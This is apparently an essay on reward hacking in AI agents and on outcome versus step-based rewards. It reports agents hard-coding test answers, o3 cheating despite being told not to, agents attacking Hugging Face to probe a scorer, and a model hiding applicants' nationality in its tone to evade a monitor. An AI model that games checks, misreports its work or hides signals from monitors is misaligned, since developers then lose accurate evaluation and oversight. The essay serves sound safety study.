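A compiler translates code into instructions that a computer can run. In the first row, the agent used an ordinary compiler to work out the correct output of every visible test program in advance, then stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" just looked up the answers. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that worked for some programs, but AIDE discarded it because the stored answers scored higher on the visible tests. This is an extremal failure like the one in the best-of-n example.

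### Gaming or incompetence?

Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking. This is correct in the broad sense of the term, but it suggests that the agents cheated, when much of the evidence points to incompetence.

When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. The most common failure resembled the database in the table, where the code for grouping results could not use the columns that the code for joining tables had added. They accept that this failure is not deliberate, and a human beginner could easily write the same database.

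They also gave the agents visible tests that combined features. If the agents had only lacked a reason to make the features work together, these tests should have closed the gap. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, a difference of about three of that task's 11 hidden tests. But on the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. The agents apparently found some of the combinations too difficult.

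Stronger models have smaller gaps, which fits this explanation, because a weak programmer may get each feature working but fail to connect them. The trend could also mean that weaker models take shortcuts more often. But Rogero cites two studies, one by the software company Cursor and one called ImpossibleBench, that looked for cheating more directly. Both found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for GPT models in one study and Claude models in the other. This makes it more likely that SpecBench's trend reflects skill.

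The benchmark's design may explain part of why the gap grows with code size. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, or about 10 per thousand lines, while the long tasks average 54 for 45,600 lines, or about 1.2 per thousand. The gap might grow less if developers wrote more tests for longer programs.

The compiler in the fourth row shows how a gap can arise without any sign of cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler under continuous human supervision, and the compiler passes a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. Nearly all its failures on the hidden tests came from accepting invalid programs that it should have rejected. Nobody had noticed this problem because the standard collection contains only valid programs.

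An earlier experiment by the same group is similarly ambiguous. Agents tried to speed up small pieces of code used in training neural networks. In 73.8 per cent of cases the code ran faster in isolation but did not speed up the training as a whole, and Zhao and colleagues counted all of these as reward hacking. Some may have been real improvements to a step that takes up very little of the total time. But whether or not the agents were reward hacking, the visible score became a worse guide to real success with more optimisation. The gap between the rates of apparent and real success grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 rounds to 57.8 after 100.

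SpecBench is therefore good evidence that visible tests can badly overstate a program's quality, but weak evidence about how often agents cheat. The first finding is enough for someone who only wants a working database. A developer who wants to fix the problem also needs to know its cause. If the agent can't connect the features, it needs more skill, but if it stores the answers, the developer needs a check the agent can't predict.

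### Exploits that earned nothing

A well-designed final check can withstand a lot of gaming. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) set 20 long software tasks, such as building a working copy of the messaging service Slack, each of which would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. It tested 13 combinations of agent and model, with five attempts at every task. Every combination solved less than 30 per cent.

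The score depended only on what the agent submitted at the end. Most tasks came with visible tests to help the agent, but stricter hidden checks decided the result. Before accepting a task, Desai and colleagues had an AI agent look for ways to pass it without doing the work, and they revised the task if it found one. To guard against cheating, they also restricted network access for some tasks and combined different kinds of check, such as comparing a program's output with that of the original and measuring its speed. When a second AI agent tried out the finished product as a user would, the lower of the two scores counted.

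Afterwards, they used a language model to help search the records of all the runs for signs of cheating. The agent at least attempted an exploit in 13.8 per cent of runs. It submitted one in 10.2 per cent, or 132 runs, none of which earned any reward. The rate varied greatly between models. GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 26 per cent of its 200 runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5 per cent.

This does not prove that exploits never work. If each of the 132 had independently had a 2.3 per cent chance of success, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none succeed. More seriously, an exploit good enough to pass the checks might also have escaped the search for cheating and been counted as an honest success. Desai and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds, and mention that their search could miss programs that silently fit the visible tests too closely.

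Most failures did not involve cheating. In a subset of the tasks, Desai and colleagues identified the cause of 526 failures. About 42 per cent were programs that did not work, and 31 per cent were runs that timed out. Reward hacking accounted for 15 per cent, even though they put a failure in that category whenever they saw any sign of cheating.

A full round of testing costs tens of thousands of dollars. The checks also relied on knowing what a correct result looks like, because a person had written a reference solution for every task. Someone who asks an AI system to solve an open research problem has no reference solution to compare the result with.

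### Scores from a model that cheats

METR reported in 2025 that o3, an OpenAI model, reward-hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs on one collection of tasks. On a second collection, the rate was more than 43 times as high, and o3 reward-hacked in every run of one task. METR suggests that the difference may be because o3 could read the entire scoring program in the second collection, though those tasks were perhaps also harder. Publishing a check can make the goal clearer to honest workers, but it also makes the check easier to exploit.

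Older cases of reward hacking, such as a boat-racing agent that circled for points, involved systems with no idea of what their designers wanted. METR concluded that o3 often did know. After o3 had produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. (On some other tasks, o3 reliably judged that its cheating was what the user wanted.)

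Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. On one task, METR ran the original instructions and four variants 20 times each.

| Addition to the instructions | Runs with a plan to reward-hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward-hack | 70% |
| Results will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

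Each run counts for five percentage points, so the rise to 95 per cent comes from only three runs and may well be chance. People who attempted METR's tasks almost never cheated in this way, even though they earned more for a better score. But they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and a few used them.

METR probably did not find every case. It used two methods, inspecting unusually high scores and having another language model read the records. To compare them, it applied both to a set of runs by an earlier model. The inspection found three cases, including two of the four that the language model found. If the inspection also found half of all cases, there were about six in total, one more than the five METR knew about. But subtle cheating is likely to escape both methods, so the real number could be much higher.

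By June 2026, cheating had become a serious obstacle to measuring what models can do. METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The time horizon it calculated depended mainly on how it scored the cheating.

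| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

How METR counts cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving three honestly, failing three and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if METR leaves out the cheating attempts.

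METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if you want to know how often the model will do the job properly. But this may underestimate what the model could do, because it may have been able to do some of the tasks on which it cheated. Counting cheating as success overestimates what it can do, at least on the tasks METR set. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. These were already scarce. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

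METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The lowest would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, and the highest would put it far ahead. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Cheating can also do harm outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI gave a large number of agents a security test that unintentionally included many impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 agents trying to satisfy the automated scorer attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

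When a task is impossible, a system that seeks only a passing score can get one only by cheating. Developers can use tasks they know are impossible to catch cheating, because any pass must be false.

### Training on a flawed check

A flawed check does more damage in training than in testing, because training makes whatever earns a high score more common. If an agent stores the test answers and is rewarded, it will be more likely to do so again. It may also learn to misbehave in other ways. According to Rogero's summary of a study Anthropic published in November 2025, models that learned to reward-hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Developers who tested such a model only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

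The study also tested telling models during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The idea is that a model that exploits a flaw in the test is then following instructions, so rewarding it doesn't reinforce disobedience. Rogero describes this as more successful than other remedies, but says it has known gaps and researchers have a poor understanding of why it works.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning makes behaviour that was followed by reward more likely, but does not necessarily make the model pursue reward itself. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing agent from the same period that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead, because running right had usually led to the coin.

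Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. The compiler made of stored answers is weak evidence that the agent that wrote it meets this definition. The agent may have been pursuing a high score, or it may have picked up a habit of storing answers whenever it sees tests. The buyer gets a useless compiler in both cases, which is why Wiener's argument did not need machines to have a will. The difference matters for predicting what else the agent will do. A habit of storing answers is a problem mainly where there are answers to store, but a system that pursues reward might behave well only while it believes that someone is grading it.

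Turner limits his argument to certain methods of reinforcement learning, and language models complicate it. These models have usually been trained on a lot of text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so they can already reason about what a grader rewards. If this reasoning leads to high scores, training will strengthen it.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether this happens. A model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers act alike whenever the two agree, so good behavior alone doesn't show which one a model follows. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and its developers. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership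 preferred honesty, and in the other set these preferences were reversed. Each set covered both preferences because a model that learned only what the grader rewarded might assume that its developers preferred it too.

The researchers used two versions of o3, one from early in its reinforcement learning and one from late, neither of which had received safety training. They gave both versions a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

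| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78, so the late version depended much more on what it believed about the grader. A separate experiment used an open model that had already learned to cheat on tests during training. That training raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 points to 86.

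These results count against the strongest form of Turner's claim. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished, even though the documents described leadership as preferring completion. That comes close to choosing reward over completing the task. But the promise test covered only one situation, and the documents may have made honesty more prominent in general, since both early copies broke the promise less often than before. Højmark and colleagues also do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Turner's warning still applies to anyone who assumes that reinforcement learning must make a model pursue reward.

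Not every model learns to cheat easily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, built to study how the behaviour emerges. The researchers had more trouble than expected producing it with reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to another. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily.

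METR warned in 2025 that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating during training also rewards cheating that the monitor can't detect. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and the monitor catches the 90 obvious cases. The penalty discourages those, but the ten subtle ones still earn a full reward. After enough training, the monitor may find nothing, and the developers won't know whether the cheating has stopped or become harder to see. METR suggested using the monitor to find faults in the scoring program instead, and then repairing them so that the cheat no longer works and the model gains nothing by hiding it.

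## Rewarding the steps instead of only the result

A final check can come too late or miss bad work, so an obvious remedy is to judge the work step by step. Outcome-based training rewards only the final result, whereas process supervision scores the steps, either alone or along with the result. If a system is trained to raise a step's score, that score is an intermediate reward, and it is a proxy like any other. A task with fifty scored steps gives the system fifty more chances to score well without doing what people want. This is the basis of the strongest objection to Wiener's argument, that a reliable test of the finished result may be harder to game than scores for the steps.

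Developers still use intermediate rewards, mainly because models can learn very slowly from final results alone. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models on mathematics, the model attempts the same problem several times, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. If every attempt fails, none beats the average, so training has nothing to reinforce. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance (0.99⁸) of failing all eight of its attempts. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that after a full pass of training, two small models still got no reward on about 78 per cent of the problems in one difficult collection. Even when an attempt succeeds, GRPO gives every step in it the same credit, including the useless ones.

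### A boat and a bicycle that went in circles

Most people would say the aim of the boat-racing video game CoastRunners is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on these points by researchers who assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 per cent more on average than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

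DeepMind (2020) calls the points a shaping reward, which is a reward given on the way to a goal that makes the goal easier to learn. Here, the shaping reward changed the best policy from racing to circling.

Almost twenty years earlier, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had a similar problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

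Riding in circles earned reward because the agent lost nothing for moving away from the goal. Suppose it earns one point for every metre it gets closer to a distant goal. A lap of a circle with a 30-metre radius brings it 60 metres closer and then takes it 60 metres away, so it earns 60 points per lap. If the goal is a kilometre away, riding straight there earns 1,000 points. Seventeen laps earn 1,020, and the agent can keep circling to earn more.

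### Charging for lost progress

The bicycle's reward would have worked better if riding away had cost as much as riding closer had earned. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives the bonus

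F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of its ordinary reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts if it comes one step later. If γ = 1, the bonus is simply the rise in potential.

Klassen gives a small example with γ = 1. It has four positions, here called A, B, C and D, with the goal after D. The move that reaches the goal earns 100 points, and every other move loses 1. If the designer adds 3 points for each move forward between A and D, moving from A to B earns 2 points and moving back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point. The designer could instead give A, B, C and D potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. Each move forward between A and D would still earn 3 extra points, but each move back would lose 3 extra.

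| Route | No bonus | 3 points for each move forward | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round trip from A to B and back | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight from A to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| 20 round trips, then to the goal | 57 | 126 | 66 |

With the flat bonus, the agent does best by going back and forth for as long as it can. With the potential-based bonus, circling earns nothing extra, because the bonuses around any loop cancel. For a loop through A, B and C, they add up to

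[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

The same cancellation happens with discounting. A bonus received after t steps counts γᵗ times as much, so it contributes γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ). When we add up the bonuses, each potential between the first and last state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the final state has a potential of zero, this is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy that starts in s₀. The bonuses therefore can't change how these policies rank.

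The γ in the formula is essential. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the bonus were only Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The agent would gain 3 points by moving from a potential of 0 to 3, then lose 3 points by moving back one step later, a loss that discounting reduces to 2.7. It would be 0.3 points ahead despite ending where it started. With the correct formula, the gain and the discounted loss are both 2.7.

Ng and colleagues also proved that only bonuses of this form are safe in every possible environment. Other bonuses may be harmless in a particular environment, as the flat bonus is on a path where the agent can't turn back. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) relates the idea to conservative fields in physics, such as gravity. A hiker who returns to her starting point has gained no net height, whatever route she took.

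Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, the bonus has the same effect on learning as giving the agent better initial estimates of what its actions are worth. The potential is therefore a hint that experience can correct. The ideal hint would be the true value of each state, but a designer who knew that would already have solved the task. The designer instead has to guess what good progress looks like, as Wiener's reviewer does when comparing a half-finished job with expectations. A bad guess may slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

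Potential-based shaping also preserves any faults in the original reward. If OpenAI had added a potential-based bonus to the points in CoastRunners, circling in the lagoon would still have earned more reward than finishing the race.

### When step scores preserve the best outcome

Step scores for language models usually come from a process reward model, which is trained to judge each step of a solution, or from a general-purpose language model acting as a judge, so most of them aren't differences in potential. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) gives a condition that covers these scores too.

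At each point in a task, some actions allow the highest total of step rewards from then on, and some allow the best final outcome. Maximising the step rewards is certain to preserve the best outcome if and only if every action of the first kind is also of the second kind. If h is everything that has happened so far, the condition is

A_steps(h) ⊆ A_outcome(h) for every h.

This follows almost directly from the definitions, but developers can use it to decide what to compare. The scores don't need to be the right size, and individual ones can be wrong, as long as the totals favour an action that leads to the best outcome. Accurate scores for immediate progress can still lead the agent to a worse outcome. Suppose the agent needs an address that has been torn in two, and neither half is useful alone. Finding the first half earns nothing for immediate progress, so an agent that maximises that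 score will look for a slightly informative clue elsewhere.

Wu and colleagues also show how much error is tolerable. If the best action has an outcome value of 0.8 and the next best 0.6, step-based values within 0.1 of the true ones can't reverse the order. If they can be off by 0.12, the better action could come out at 0.68 and the worse one at 0.72.

Wu and colleagues tested the condition on an artificial task in which a small neural network chooses which tools to call, with a penalty for each call, before guessing a hidden answer. Networks trained on the final outcome behaved most like the optimal plan, which takes later tool calls into account, while those trained on immediate progress behaved most like a rule that looks only one step ahead. When the researchers credited each action with more of the progress that came after it, the trained networks moved from the one-step rule towards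 the optimal plan. A potential-based bonus also kept them close to that plan. However, the researchers wrote the scoring rules by hand for small tasks, and say the results do not establish what happens when a learned judge makes mistakes.

### The evidence for judging steps

Some of the best evidence for judging steps comes from mathematics, where a faulty argument can still reach the right answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training on steps with training on final answers alone, using school-level problems. Training on final answers produced about as many correct answers with less labelling, but correct reasoning also required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated that feedback.

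Among solutions with the right answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0 per cent to 3.4 per cent. Checking only the answers would have missed this improvement. The 14.0 per cent was the previous best result, not the result of an otherwise identical system without step feedback, so step feedback may not account for all of the improvement.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved on to competition problems. They collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and trained a process reward model on them. Out of 1,860 attempts at each problem, the one this model scored highest had the right answer 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers. They used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the problem-solving model. Choosing the best of 1,860 attempts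 applies about 6.5 nats of optimisation pressure, by the earlier formula for best-of-n sampling.

Checking a finished proof means reading its steps, because there is no answer to look up. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained one model to grade complete proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and used the grades to train another model to write proofs. A grader can give a bad proof the right grade while inventing faults, so DeepSeek also rewarded it for reporting faults that a further check found to be real. With a lot of computation for each problem, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The main grade comes only after the proof is finished, but it depends on every step, so it serves much the same purpose as process supervision.

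In a 2026 method, Agrawal and colleagues use step scores to supplement the final check. They use a process reward model, which scores individual steps, only when every attempt at a problem has failed. When at least one attempt succeeds and another fails, training compares final answers instead. They report that average accuracy rose by about 20 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12 per cent for one with 7 billion.

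Their method also removes one way of gaming the step scores, since raising all the totals for a problem equally has no effect. But splitting the same argument into more steps could still raise the reward, because each step earns the sum of its own score and those of later steps. If every step scores 0.8, the first step earns 8.0 in a ten-step argument and 4.0 in a five-step one.

Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, trained agents to operate phone apps. They used a language model to extract milestones, such as clicking the search button, from successful attempts, and gave failed attempts partial credit for reaching them. The milestones counted for less as training went on. One model trained this way solved 44.0 per cent of a set of Android tasks, compared with 39.7 per cent when trained on final results alone and 36.2 per cent when trained with ordinary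 step scores.

On the hardest tasks, training on final results seemed to reduce the success rate from 14.3 to 9.5 per cent, while training with milestones raised it to 19.0 per cent. But these percentages match three, two and four successes out of 21 tasks, so each change from 14.3 per cent may be due to a single task.

### The evidence against rewarding them

Ten months before *DeepSeekMath-V2*, DeepSeek used fixed rules instead of learned reward models to train the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first version of its R1 model. The rules checked the answer and its format. In the *DeepSeek-R1* report (2025), DeepSeek explained that learned reward models can lead to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes extra resources and complicates the process. Scoring steps raised further problems, because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning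 and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek still accepted that process reward models, which score steps, are good at ranking finished answers.

DeepSeek's decisions to avoid a learned judge for R1-Zero and to use one for proofs are compatible. R1-Zero trained on problems whose answers a program could check, so a learned judge would have made a reliable test less reliable. No such test existed for proofs in ordinary language.

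Agrawal and colleagues saw the kind of reward hacking that DeepSeek described. When they combined the step scores into one reward and trained on it directly, the step scores rose while the results of the final check stayed flat. Combining scores also means that a single scoring mistake can greatly lower the reward. If the reward is the product of ten step scores of 0.95, it is 0.60, but if the judge wrongly scores one step at 0.3, it falls to 0.19. The process reward model they examined was also less reliable on harder problems, where it gave many correct solutions low scores.

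In the clearest recent example, *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to make parts of film trailers. The model chose shots in a task called Content Selection, and added sound and transitions in a much longer one called Fine Cut. Two other kinds of task covered ordering and trimming the shots. One language model judged each turn of the work. The final score came from a different language model, from a direct comparison with the real trailer, or from both. The table shows average scores, where 1 is the maximum, and the share of runs that hit a limit and stopped early.

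| Training | Content Selection | Fine Cut | All tasks | Runs cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Final result only | 0.821 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Final result and steps, fixed weight | 0.482 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Final result and steps, step weight reduced to zero | 0.804 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

When the step scores had a fixed weight, they kept rising through training while the final scores began to fall. The step rewards encouraged the model to inspect images and reason about them, which probably helped at first. Later it made about 166 tool calls per run, compared with 52 after training on final results alone, and often ran out of budget before delivering anything. On Content Selection, it did about as well as a program that selects every shot, which would score 0.478. A potential-based bonus would have cancelled the reward for work that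 didn't improve the result, but the step rewards had no such correction.

Yet the best overall result, in the last row, also came from step rewards. The researchers reduced the weight of the step scores to zero between the 20th and 30th of 50 training updates. Most of the gain came from Fine Cut, where successful and failed runs both mix many good turns with many bad ones, so a single score for the whole run doesn't distinguish the good turns from the bad.

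This gain is less certain for two reasons. The researchers chose when to reduce the weight after seeing where the first run went wrong. Also, only language models judged Fine Cut, and the judges of the turns and of the result both came from Google's Gemini family, so the trained model may have learned preferences that they share. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, warns more generally that training and evaluation signals may rest on the same assumptions about progress. Shared preferences can't fully explain the gain, though, because the score for ordering shots also rose, from 0.500 to 0.552, and that score depends only on a comparison with the real trailer.

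### Reviews and rewards

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate two uses of a step score. It can serve as a review, which informs a person who can still turn back, or as a reward, which the system is trained to increase. A score used as a reward can lose its value as information.

Wiener was asking for reviews, and most of the training methods above don't provide them. In the film-editing study, one model judged another, and a program adjusted the second model based on those judgments. This made feedback more frequent, but no person was involved in it. The researchers did the reviewing themselves when they compared the step scores with the final scores, saw that the two had diverged, and changed the weighting for another run.

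Anyone who watched the CoastRunners boat for a minute would have seen that it wasn't racing. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped it from circling. Counting more target hits would not have helped, because the boat was already collecting those.

The objection to Wiener is therefore right about what to train on when a reliable final check exists. In that case, rewarding only the finished result gives the system fewer ways to score without succeeding, and step scores are safest as potential-based hints or temporary help. When the final check is weak, as SpecBench found for long programs, training on it is risky too. A developer who rewards only the final result can still have someone read the work in progress, with the power to stop it.

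Like Samuel's checkers program, a system trained only on outcomes needs many finished attempts, including failures that people can tolerate. If a result takes ten years to appear, or a single failure would be ruinous, the system won't have enough finished attempts to learn from. Developers then have to reward steps based on someone's judgement about where those steps will lead, as in a training method called MONA.

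## Training on human approval of each step

A chess teacher can judge a pupil's move right away by whether it looks like a good idea, or wait until the game is over and credit the moves that led to a win. Some AI safety researchers propose training AI systems only on the first kind of judgement. A person approves the steps that look promising, and how the whole plan turns out does not affect training.

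### From approved actions to supervised processes

Paul Christiano described an early version in 2014 and called it an approval-directed agent. In his example, an agent called Arthur has an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In chess, Arthur would play the move that Hugh considers best, even if there is a better move that Hugh wouldn't understand. The quality of play therefore depends on whichever of the two is weaker.

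Christiano accepted this limit because he thought such agents would fail gracefully. If Hugh is tired and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work, and someone will probably notice. But an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from the people who could correct it.

Hugh's ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for waiting and −1,000 for driving onto a collapsing bridge, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, and Arthur waits.

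The research organisation Ought applied similar thinking to machine learning in general. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), also published as "Supervise Process, not Outcomes", compares two ways to build a business adviser. One learns from which trades, product launches and hires made money. The other imitates decisions that a human supervisor, using AI tools to examine them, judges good before the results are known. People already trust some work because they understand how it is done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

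According to Ought, supervising the process would work for tasks where data on outcomes are expensive or impossible to collect, such as predicting the effects of a vaccine over decades. It would also leave the system no outcome measure to game. But people would need to break a long task into short ones that make sense individually. They would also have to resist the strong temptation to train the whole system on a final score, because doing so can almost always improve that score. Ought points out that the parts then lose their separate meanings, so nobody can check them one at a time.

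### How MONA removes the reward for a hidden plan

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because it considers one step at a time. The foresight comes from the overseer's approval.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in state sᵢ learns to choose the action a that maximises

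r(sᵢ, a) + E[γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …].

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and E means the average over everything that might happen next. The terms in brackets give an action credit for all the rewards that follow it. MONA replaces them with a single term, and the agent maximises

r(sᵢ, a) + A(sᵢ, a).

The approval A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

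In one of the experiments, an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns up to 0.1 for correct tests and up to 1 for the share of its own tests that the program passes. Suppose it could write either thorough tests or trivial ones, and its program would pass 80 per cent of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. With γ = 1, the rewards are as follows.

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
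|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Later reward for the program | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Credit for writing these tests, ordinary training | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Credit for writing these tests, MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because they make the next step easier. Under MONA, the program still earns its reward, but the choice of tests gets no credit for it. The overseer doesn't need to detect the scheme, because an overseer who doesn't understand it has no reason to give its first step extra approval. Scoring each step, as in process supervision, would not be enough, because ordinary training would still credit each step with later rewards.

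Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present state, reward and approval, but none to influence later ones. This does not guarantee good behaviour. An agent may still take the first step of an exploit because that step looks good on its own, or it may have picked up bad habits in other training.

MONA also relies more on the overseer than potential-based shaping does, because it removes the later rewards that could correct a poor hint. If the overseer wrongly prefers trivial tests, the agent will learn to write them.

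### Trivial tests, coded loan summaries and a blocked camera

In the full version of the programming experiment, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Each attempt had four steps.

1. The agent read a short Python problem and wrote ten tests for it.
2. A separate language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered.
3. The agent read its own tests and wrote a program.
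4. The program earned a reward for the share of those tests it passed, with a small penalty for length.

Farquhar and colleagues trained agents with and without MONA, ten times each, and checked the agents' programs against better tests that the agents never saw. With ordinary training, reward rose, but results on the hidden tests were poor. The agents trained with MONA earned less reward but did much better on the hidden tests.

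One problem asked for a program that sorts a list. After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, which passed all ten tests. The MONA agent's program sorted the list.

The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. Without that instruction, ordinary training still led to the exploit and MONA still avoided it, but the MONA agent learned nothing new.

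In the second experiment, the agent had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only its summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. In the invented data, every applicant who should be accepted was Welsh and every applicant who should be rejected was English. Comparing income with expenses gave the right answer only 70 per cent of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

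Ordinary training produced a higher score than that, even though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The agent had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it stressed how little money she had left. Switching nationalities greatly reduced the accuracy of its decisions. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and switching nationalities made no difference.

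This is good evidence that ordinary training can create hidden signals, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused the agent to hide them. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The agent still left nationality out of the text and conveyed it through the tone.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box falling into the hole. The researchers want the agent to push only one box into the hole, but the agent earns a point for each box and loses 0.01 per move. An agent that plans far enough ahead can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

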